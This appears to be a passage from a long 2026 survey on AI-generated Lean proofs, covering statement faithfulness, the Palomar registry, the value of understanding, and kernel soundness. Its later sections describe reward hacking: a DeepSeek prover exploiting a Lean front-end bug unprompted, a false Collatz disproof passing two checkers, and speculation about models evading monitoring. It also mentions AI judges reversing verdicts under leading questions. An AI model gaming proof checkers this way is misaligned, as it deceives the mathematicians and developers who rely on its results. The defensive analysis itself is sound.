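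*How rigid is maximum cardinality search* (2026) shows what more thorough testing involves. It studies a way of listing the points of a network in which the next point is always the one with the most links to points already listed, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. These rules should leave no choice at any step, so the authors proved in Lean that each network has exactly one such ordering. They also wrote a program that computes the ordering and proved that its output satisfies the definition. Outside Lean, a Python script added and removed links in random networks of up to 200 points and confirmed that the program's updated orderings were still correct.

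One of the paper's definitions counts a point's links to the list by taking the number of points on the list and subtracting the number that have no link to that point. This is the same subtraction that ruined the Goldbach statement. It is safe here because the second number can never be larger than the first, but a reader who did not know how Lean subtracts would not know to check this.

Another definition, `FlipOf`, is supposed to describe two networks that differ by a single link, but as written it also covers two identical networks. This is harmless when a theorem assumes `FlipOf`, because the theorem then covers an extra case, but a theorem with `FlipOf` as its conclusion would prove less than the name suggests.

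Tests like these narrow what a definition can mean, and each is far shorter than the code it tests. But they catch only the errors their author thought of, and in a fully automated project that author may be the same AI system that wrote the definitions.

### The Palomar registry

In *Palomar* (August 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao announced a public registry built around this division of labour. He did so because AI-generated proofs with Lean code were multiplying, and a mathematician who doesn't know Lean could not easily tell whether the code proved what its authors claimed. Someone has to check that the proofs compile, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the description in ordinary language. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, incubated the registry with an institute called ICARM.

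An author submits a fixed version of a code repository with three main parts. A challenge file states the results in Lean, briefly enough for a person to read. A solution module proves them at any length. A third file describes them in ordinary language and discloses, among other things, how the authors used AI. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly what the challenge states. A large language model then judges whether the challenge matches the description. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review's comments, so anyone can repeat the model's check by eye.

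Palomar keeps the reading manageable by limiting the challenge file to 1,000 lines and requiring an explanatory note for each definition the statement needs. The file can draw on Mathlib, Tau Ceti or CSLib, another Lean library, but Palomar prominently flags the use of Tau Ceti or CSLib because they give the reader more to trust. The proposed Hodge statement, with its 10,000 extra lines, would not fit. The classification of finite simple groups might fit because its definitions are in Tau Ceti, though those definitions would be just as long.

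Palomar gave the network paper's entry, for example, a trust level of "high" and a neutral review with no warnings. Its one reservation was that the challenge file, at 742 lines, was longer than Palomar prefers readers to have to audit. The entry is in its third version. The second assumed certain bounds for every point in the network, while the third assumes them only for points not yet on the list. The third version is stronger because it assumes less. Comparator could not have determined which version matched the paper.

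Who writes the challenge also matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, also uses Comparator, but its organisers fix a trusted Lean statement before any AI system starts work, so the system cannot make the problem easier by changing the statement. Authors who submit to Palomar, by contrast, write the challenge, the proof and the description themselves. Comparator guarantees only that their proof matches their own statement, which leaves the language model to catch any misstatement.

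Language models can miss errors in formal statements that a mechanical test finds. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examines formal versions of problems that have a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement cannot be faithful. Two AI judges reviewed 225 statements flagged in this way. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 37 as faithful, and a GPT model passed 17, all among Gemini's 37. When told that Lean had accepted two answers, both models changed their verdict on all 17. The follow-up question was leading, so they may partly have been deferring to the questioner.

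Tao stresses that Palomar's checks fall well short of human peer review and that the registry is not a journal. Authors who register results there repeat the warning. For example, *Sharp p-adic Extrema and Least Extremal Rows for Restricted Binomial GCDs* (2026) states that registration is not evidence that a result is new.

The entry numbers appear to restart each day, since that paper is number 33 for 30 September and *Greedy Uniformity on Trees* (2026) is number 3 for 1 October. If 33 means there were about that many entries in one day, a human panel would struggle to read the statements at that rate.

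An earlier registry did reserve the comparison for people. GasStationManager's *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (2026) announced it in February 2026, when it had two repositories. The registry was to check proofs automatically and give human experts a place to sign off on each statement. Some authors already leave the comparison to AI. According to noze, OpenAI's ten results were labelled "agent-reviewed". *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book, links 95 of its 253 numbered results to a Lean claim. According to its appendix, AI rather than a person reviewed whether the Lean statements match the text.

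## The view that understanding is scarcer than correctness

On a third view, mathematicians may gain little from a proof even if it passes every kernel and its formal statement means exactly what its author intended, because they valued proofs mainly as a sign that somebody had understood something. That sign used to be reliable, since hardly anyone could write a long correct proof without understanding why it worked, but AI systems can now prove theorems in ways that nobody can yet explain.

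### Thurston's account of progress

The classic source for this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), an essay by William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century. Thurston began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because he thought it a mistake to begin with how they prove theorems. He measured their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

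His first example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, which caused controversy. Thurston believed the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota had reacted the same way in 1985. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him answering "Not really" when asked whether the computer had settled the question. Rota wanted a proof to be insightful as well as correct.

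Thurston uses the derivative, a basic idea of calculus, to illustrate what he means by understanding. He lists seven ways to think about it, including the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation to a curve. Each took him effort to absorb. A formal library needs only one definition, from which the rest follow, and Thurston warns that the differences between such ideas start to disappear when people translate them into precise definitions. A formal proof can therefore be complete and still leave out much of what a mathematician would want to learn from it.

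Thurston also thought that understanding was how mathematicians caught mistakes. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak. He cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before they could check the details. They were right about the ideas, but the proof Wiles had announced had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed in 1994.

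This part of the essay is the most outdated. Thurston called formalization a worthwhile project and expected mathematicians to use proof assistants eventually, but he considered formal proofs mostly irrelevant for the time being because human checking worked well. Mathematicians no longer need to understand an argument to be sure it is correct. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, even though nobody could explain the proof at the time.

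Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, were not persuaded by it. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they said Thurston was describing the understanding a teacher might want to instil in students. They also suggested that his analysis fitted other sciences better, because mathematics has unusually effective ways of showing that a result is reliable.

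### Answers and solutions

In *After Math*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that the Navier–Stokes problem still has no solution. The post appeared on 12 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its result. De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI answered the question, and they call its Lean proof a genuine and important contribution because it makes the answer certain. But they think a real solution has to be both a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, and an intelligible one, which contains ideas that experts can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they know and use elsewhere.

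Mathematicians need correctness as well as understanding. Jaffe and Quinn used one of Thurston's theorems as a warning because he had presented a major insight without a sufficiently complete proof, and such work can block a field as well as inspire it. Flyspeck began because Hales had an intelligible proof of the Kepler conjecture that referees could not fully check. In both cases mathematicians had the ideas but lacked certainty, whereas with AI-generated proofs they often have certainty without the ideas.

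*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show what a correct proof might leave out. A valid but opaque machine proof in 1990 would have settled the question without giving mathematicians the discoveries that made the eventual proof important. The theorem itself has few applications, but Wiles's proof established a deep connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, which number theorists study for many other reasons.

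A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would make the many results that assume it unconditional, whether or not anyone could follow the proof. Thurston himself noted that people sometimes want a validated result they can quote and rely on without learning the proof. The value of an opaque proof therefore varies greatly from theorem to theorem.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) take a more radical position in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that a proof can be correct and have no value of the kind mathematicians seek, and that some flawed proofs have had exceptional value. They also argue that formal proofs are not why mathematicians believe theorems. Logicians designed formal systems to fit arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so on this account confidence precedes formal proof. That was a fair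 description when they published it in February, but nine months later the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came first and was the only reason anyone had for confidence. Their claim that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics does not depend on whether confidence or formal proof comes first.

### Spoiled problems

On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao raised the further worry that an AI solution might contaminate a problem as a source of further advances. His example was Navier–Stokes. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods, so a theorem about whether the equations can break down would change little in practice. Much of the problem's value lay in what people might discover while working on it. Tao had seen it as a promising case for using AI tools both to help solve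 the problem and to prepare the next round of research. He now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would solve the problem without preparing that research. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were getting little out of OpenAI's solution.

Something similar happened to Thurston without any AI. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought many approachable questions remained. He blamed people's departure on his papers, which were too hard for newcomers to learn from, and on a system of credit that gave people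 little reason to work in a field where someone else was proving the theorems.

He behaved differently in his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He sent explanatory notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish everything he could prove, which left theorems for others to find. By his account, that field thrived. This is one mathematician's memory of two fields that also differed in other ways, but it makes Tao's fear more plausible. An AI company that releases hundreds of theorems at once could drive mathematicians out of a field, and it has less reason than he did to hold theorems back.

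In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, starts from a sentiment he finds throughout the profession, that proofs were always a proxy for understanding. He suggests rewarding "motivated explanation" as highly as mathematicians have rewarded proofs of open problems. He means work that answers the question "how would you think of that?", even if only specialists can follow it.

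Such an explanation breaks several rules of proof. A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a concept only after showing the problem it solves. It may start with a slightly wrong idea, provided the reader can see why someone would try it, and repair the idea as it fails. It also has to show why the theorem was worth stating. Sanderson's example is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, whose editor, Timothy Gowers, estimated that the book took half his working time for about five years. Gowers said that winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had left him freer to take on such work. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*, adds that Sanderson would like mathematicians to treat open problems of exposition as seriously as other open problems, and to count good textbooks when they hire.

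Sanderson concedes that no one can measure explanations as cleanly as proofs, and that there "will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He does offer a practical test, but a person still has to apply it by asking, for each new idea, whether the reader can tell where it came from.

### How quickly people explained the AI results of 2026

In July 2026 mathematicians learned that AI had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a point with coordinates x, y, z to a new point by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

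a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Checking the counterexample is easy but doesn't explain why it works. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the example "a massive miracle" when presented this way. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients must be zero, although each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Others soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it so that readers need little specialist knowledge. He started from a three-dimensional shape in five-dimensional space that polynomial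 changes of variable turn into ordinary three-dimensional space, then built the map there with as few coincidences as he could, though some remained.

An easier case came the following month. The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala conjecture concerns copies of a signal, each shifted in time and in frequency. A pure sine wave cancels out when added to a copy shifted by half a wavelength. The conjecture was that no finite combination of such copies can cancel if the signal fades away. Four mathematicians used AI to find a fading signal with twelve copies that do cancel. They wrote the final argument by hand and included a readable overview. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) was soon able to place the counterexample just beyond the cases where the conjecture had already been proved.

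The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released its refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October. Here too, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow.

The result on the invariant subspace problem came with a readable account. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample by its model Claude in a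 five-page paper with a Lean proof. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

Explanations of the three results that Levent Alpöge and his collaborators released on 20 November were at very different stages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in decreasing order of how "digested" they were:

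1. The proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force was already readable by people.
2. The corresponding proof for Navier–Stokes came with a paper that was "technically human-readable". Its strategy was clear and followed a route experts had expected, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and a rigorous argument turns it into an exact one. Someone still needed to write the proof up properly.
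3. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Tao expected its digestion to take some time, but noted that people could at least ask the human author for help.

The third proof attracted the most effort. Within two days, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had divided the argument into 14 components and outlined its steps. The first stage puts an upper limit on the difference between a weighted count of primes and its expected size. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would push the difference past that limit, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2. The later stages use familiar methods, but the first is difficult. It relies on chains of theta lifts, constructions that carry information from one family of symmetric functions to another.Setting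 the limit for primes up to x takes a chain of about √x lifts.

The day after the release, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, and by the next day it had grown to 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, then reduces the limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) gave a short derivation that also leaves out the key arithmetic bound. Twelve days after the release, people could explain how the hypothesis follows from one estimate, but not yet why the estimate holds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years, while Alpöge expects short arguments fairly soon.

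How hard a result is to understand seems to depend more on how much new machinery it uses than on how hard it is to check. The Jacobian example was easy to check and at first made no sense to anyone, though it was small enough for experts to analyze quickly. The new Navier–Stokes proof followed an expected route, which is also slight evidence against Tao's fear that AI had spoiled the subject. But specialists knew all these problems well, and people were eager to explain them. Most of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October will not attract someone like Tao or Rubinstein to explain them.

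### Explaining a proof after the check

Supporters of proof checking can reply that explanation can wait. A checked proof makes explanation easier, because nobody risks spending months on an argument that turns out to be wrong, as Brian Conrad did with Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft. Readers can also work on one part at a time. Rubinstein could leave thirteen hypotheses unproved because Lean had already checked the proof as a whole.

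People and AI systems can safely rewrite a formal proof because the kernel rechecks every version. This let Luke Sernau's team shorten the Riemann proof so much. But shorter code is not always clearer, and the version the team released for reading has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the shortest one.

AI can help with explanation too, as Rubinstein's guide shows, but it can also produce prose that explains very little. Alpöge says the first theorem in his unreleased draft of more than 250,000 pages began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

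Another reply is that formalizing a proof can teach people something. The best evidence is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Johan Commelin's team checked Peter Scholze's theorem. De Moura quotes Scholze as saying that he had been "obsessed with the proof" for much of 2019, and that Lean became an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". In June 2021, when the team had formalized the hardest part, Scholze described on Kevin Buzzard's blog what he had learned. When he set the challenge, he had not understood why his argument had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated number system. To prove a standard lemma in Lean, the team had to formalize some convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents. This made Scholze realize that his proof worked by turning a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

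In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Peter Scholze learned why his own proof worked because other people formalized it. They did this by hand, over months, while talking to him. They had to decide what each step needed, and the insight came from one of those decisions. When an AI system formalizes a proof in a few days, it makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and no mathematician has to think about any of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn by formalizing, but much weaker evidence about what they learn from a finished formal proof written by a machine.

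### Relying on a proof and giving credit for it

Weatherall and Wolfson recount a thought experiment from a 1999 paper by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The thought experiment helps separate complaints about grading from complaints about the purpose of mathematics. Since the oracle would never be wrong about whether a result was true, a complaint that applies equally to it cannot be about unreliable checking.

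Tao's warning about spoiled problems applies fully to the oracle, because it concerns what mathematicians lose when they no longer have to search, and better grading would not restore that. A passage by the mathematician Matilde Marcolli, which John Baez (2026) quotes with approval, applies fully too. Marcolli regards mathematics as a language for making sense of reality and a form of self-expression, and concludes that AI solutions are essentially irrelevant to it. Someone could accept both views and still agree that Lean can replace the people who check proofs.

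Whether De Toffoli and Duede's standard matters for grading depends on what the grade is for. An author who wants to cite the Riemann hypothesis needs to know only that it is true, and a machine-checked proof would settle that. Journal editors, prize juries and hiring committees have to decide what deserves credit. If they credit explanation, as Sanderson proposes, they will need people to judge whether an explanation succeeds.

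The same difficulty arises in training. AlphaProof's score did not depend on whether a person could follow its proofs. A developer who wanted to train an AI system to give good explanations could not use a kernel to score them.

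## Whether the checker can be trusted against a strong AI prover

Developers who train an AI system with Lean reward it when Lean accepts its proofs. Usually the system can earn that reward only by proving theorems, but if the checker has an error, an attempt that exploits the error earns the same reward as a real proof. Researchers call this reward hacking. A kernel may work well for years for honest mathematicians, who have no reason to look for its weak points, and still fail against a system that makes millions of attempts and repeats whatever works.

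On Xena, Buzzard describes two opposite reactions people might have to the papers OpenAI released in October 2026, and he thinks both are too simple. One is that the papers with Lean code must be correct. The other is that Lean's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct, because Lean has already had one serious error and could have more, which AI systems will exploit. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

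The Lean manual already treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as hostile. It lists "unaligned AI", along with proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions, as a reason to run the strictest checks.

### A model that learned to use an error in Lean

The worry has some basis in experience. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a system to write Lean proofs. In each round of reinforcement learning, the system wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A candidate earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, so the system had 8,192 chances per round to learn what Lean would accept.

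Ren and colleagues' large model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition. To their surprise, a model about a hundredth of its size solved 13 that the large one had missed. The small model often handled the sizes of finite sets with a technique that never appeared in the large model's proofs. The developers reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

Other Lean users then examined the proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, reported that at least three of the proofs proved nothing. They exploited an error in Lean's front end, the software that processes code before it reaches the kernel. The error hid a gap in each proof and kept the proof from reaching the kernel. Rute found the small model's usual technique especially suspicious because it could trigger the error. Newer versions of Lean no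 longer had the error, but DeepSeek was using an old version. Rute did not know whether anyone had noticed the problem before the model's proofs triggered it.

The kernel itself had not failed, and an axiom check would have exposed the false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorems did not exist. Rute expected DeepSeek's score on one 244-problem benchmark to drop by only one problem. But the model had produced the false proofs without being asked to cheat. In the same discussion, GasStationManager predicted that every model trained by reinforcement learning would use any such error it found, and urged laboratories to build the safest available checks into training, even if that meant some loss of speed.

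### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a false proof about the Collatz conjecture got past the kernel. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive searches have found no exception.

Lean's developers had already fixed one kernel error that month. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note of 22 July, reports that Patrick Hulin found the error with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could have used it to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The error did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

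Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and reported the error. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team posted a repair one hour later. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

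Kumar's proof exploited two unrelated errors, one in each checker. The official kernel skipped a check on some nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly through collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's error, and the latest version no longer had it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, acknowledges that the kernel error could be exploited even against Comparator, and advises users to update both checkers.

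Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel error, because the front end performs the check the kernel skipped. Some people therefore suggested restricting programs that bypass the front end. De Moura rejected this because an attacker has other ways around the front end, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own. He also stressed that the error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logical theory.

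According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post by two specialists in formal verification, Kumar used the error deliberately in launching his company, which relies on a rival checker he had helped write. The AI system therefore did not deceive its user, and the specialists add that anyone who reviewed the disproof could see the cheat. Kumar thought it a coincidence that both checkers had usable errors at the same time, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such errors had just become available.

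Soon afterward, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and found further programming errors. De Moura lists six repairs and reports that nanoda caught every one of these errors.

### Paulson's spare car

Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) about the Collatz episode two days after the repair. He objected to storing complete proof terms for another program to recheck. The terms take up a great deal of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda had also missed the false disproof. Paulson compared storing the terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

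Two days after that, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the later errors. His report answers Paulson only in part, because people found those errors through an AI-assisted search, not by noticing that nanoda disagreed with the kernel about a proof. But a user deciding whether to believe a particular proof needs a checker that rejects false ones, and nanoda would have rejected proofs that relied on any of these errors. An up-to-date copy would also have rejected Kumar's disproof.

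Paulson's second objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few simple axioms and derive inductive types from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, and the Collatz error was in that part. For anyone whose main concern is avoiding false proofs, Paulson recommends HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of Flyspeck, or its relative HOL4. He concedes that Isabelle has had such errors too.

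Nanoda's record does not resolve this second objection, and Lean's developers have since moved some way towards Paulson's position. In August Breitner announced a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, together with proofs that the constructions behave correctly. Others are working on simpler kernels. Mathematicians who followed Paulson's advice fully could not use Mathlib.

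### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on how often it fails when the first one does. Let p be the chance that a false proof gets past the first checker, and c the chance that a false proof which has passed the first also passes the second. The chance that it passes both is then

p × c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each checker on its own lets through 1 percent of false proofs:

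| How the second checker relates to the first | c | Chance that a false proof passes both |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| It shares some of the first one's errors, so 30 percent of the false proofs that pass the first also pass it | 30% | 3 in 1,000 |
| It is an exact copy | 100% | 1 in 100 |

In the first case the second checker makes a false acceptance a hundred times less likely, and in the second only about three times.

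A second checker can share the official kernel's errors. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which rechecks Lean proofs, shared the Collatz error. *Lean-for-Lean*, which describes the checker, warns that he derived it directly from the official kernel and that it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with it. Nanoda has a better record, though a short one. If each of the six repairs after Collatz fixed one error, nanoda caught all six. A checker that missed a quarter of the kernel's errors would still catch all six about 18 percent of the time (0.75⁶), so nanoda's record is compatible with a value of c far above 1 percent.

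Even checkers with no errors in common can fail together if the prover is strong enough to find a flaw in each. Suppose one false proof in fifty comes from a very strong AI system that has an independent 50 percent chance of getting it past each checker, and the other false proofs are always caught. Each checker then accepts 1 percent of all false proofs. The strong system gets a false proof past both a quarter of the time, so one false proof in 200 passes both, fifty times as many as if the checkers' overall failures were independent. If Breitner's explanation of the Collatz timing is right, something like this happened in July.

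Running each proof through several checkers would make an attack harder, because a single proof would have to exploit a flaw in every one of them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, runs checkers on both valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Thirty-six checkers had been entered by December 2026. But if strong AI systems keep getting better at finding flaws, adding imperfect checkers may only delay a successful attack. A checker that provably cannot accept a false theorem would be a more lasting defence.

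### Con-leche and con-ron

Breitner started building such a checker on 30 July. His first plan, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), was to have the program justify each step within a simpler system based on set theory. He explained the idea to Claude, and within a few weeks their program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. But it was too slow for practical use because it had to build and keep track of so many extra justifications. Breitner abandoned it for a checker with a single proof covering everything it could accept.

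De Moura (2026) announced the result, con-leche, on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote both the program and a proof that any collection of definitions and theorems the program accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, every type corresponds to a set, and every object of that type to a member of the set. A proof is an object whose type is the claim it proves, so a proof of a contradiction would have to correspond to a member of the contradiction's set. That set is empty, so con-leche can never accept such a proof.

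This rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz error, and it doesn't slow checking down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, with roughly 30 percent fewer processor instructions than the official kernel. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions.

One assumption behind trusting Lean is that the set theory used to model its logic is free of contradictions. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall a known result that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when this set theory is. The theory consists of ZFC, the standard axioms, plus the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations, and ZFC cannot prove that they exist. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that any claim about whole numbers and sets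 of whole numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this set theory. Hales similarly reassures mathematicians by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a type theory like Lean's. Relying on Lean therefore means assuming somewhat more than the standard axioms, but an AI system could exploit this only if this set theory contained a contradiction.

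The guarantee also assumes that the official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. If the kernel was wrong, the guarantee is worthless. An AI system wrote the proof, so the manual's advice about unreviewed AI-generated proofs would apply to it too. Relying on the kernel here is somewhat circular, but less so because other checkers can recheck the proof, and they only have to be right about that one proof.

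The third assumption is that Lean's compiler and the runtime work correctly. The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that the compiler makes from it. That code relies on the runtime, a set of supporting routines for tasks such as arithmetic with very large numbers. An error in the compiler or the runtime could make a correct program give a wrong answer.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which presents a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue tick marks beside the proof. The company's researchers had found the underlying error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The error was in a low-level routine for cutting out pieces of text and was unrelated to the kernel's logic. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

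To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler or runtime could affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same one. Sharing an algorithm would normally be a weakness in a second checker, but here the algorithm comes with a proof, and the unproved parts, the compilers and runtimes, are different.

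Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean as well as its own kernel, and a single command runs them all. The command also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted, rather than give a wrong answer. The two verified checkers got their first famous test in November, when they accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura warns, however, that current rechecking will not scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. Until his team finds a way to recheck only what has changed, projects this large may have to rely on the official kernel alone.

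### Whether AI systems attack the kernel unasked

The known attacks on the kernel have so far come from people looking for errors. Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit errors in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute (2025) had considered AI exploitation of Lean's quirks more broadly, including simple tricks such as contradictory assumptions. Rute described it as rare so far but fairly likely to become more common.

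DeepSeek's model is a partial exception to Breitner's observation, because it exploited Lean without being told to. But it found an error in the front end by trial and error during training, which is different from an agent that receives a hard theorem, gives up on proving it and deliberately tries to break the kernel. Breitner's evidence is also limited, since he can only report what he has seen and most training takes place inside companies. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that some of the kernel errors OpenAI reported came to light through reward hacking rather than deliberate search, without establishing whether they did.

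Max and Thomas disagree about what will happen next and have bet $256 on it. Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, wins if, within a year of the post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes 48 hours or more to expose as flawed. Otherwise Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, wins.

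Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies are putting large sums into training on Lean. A model that had learned to get past both its developers' monitoring and the kernel could probably fool many people too. Thomas agrees that further errors will surface and that some AI system will exploit them, but he is betting that people would notice quickly. Investigators can safely load the data that Comparator exports and examine it in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, when someone converts the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof back into ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it at once.

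Max's side would also win the bet with a proof that is logically valid but subtly misstates its theorem. Thomas admits that his case gives little attention to this possibility, and even a verified kernel does not protect against it.

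## How often formal statements miss what was meant

The danger from misstated theorems depends on how often people and AI systems produce them when formalizing mathematics, and on how many of them a program can catch. Several groups measured both in 2026.

### Ways to misstate a theorem

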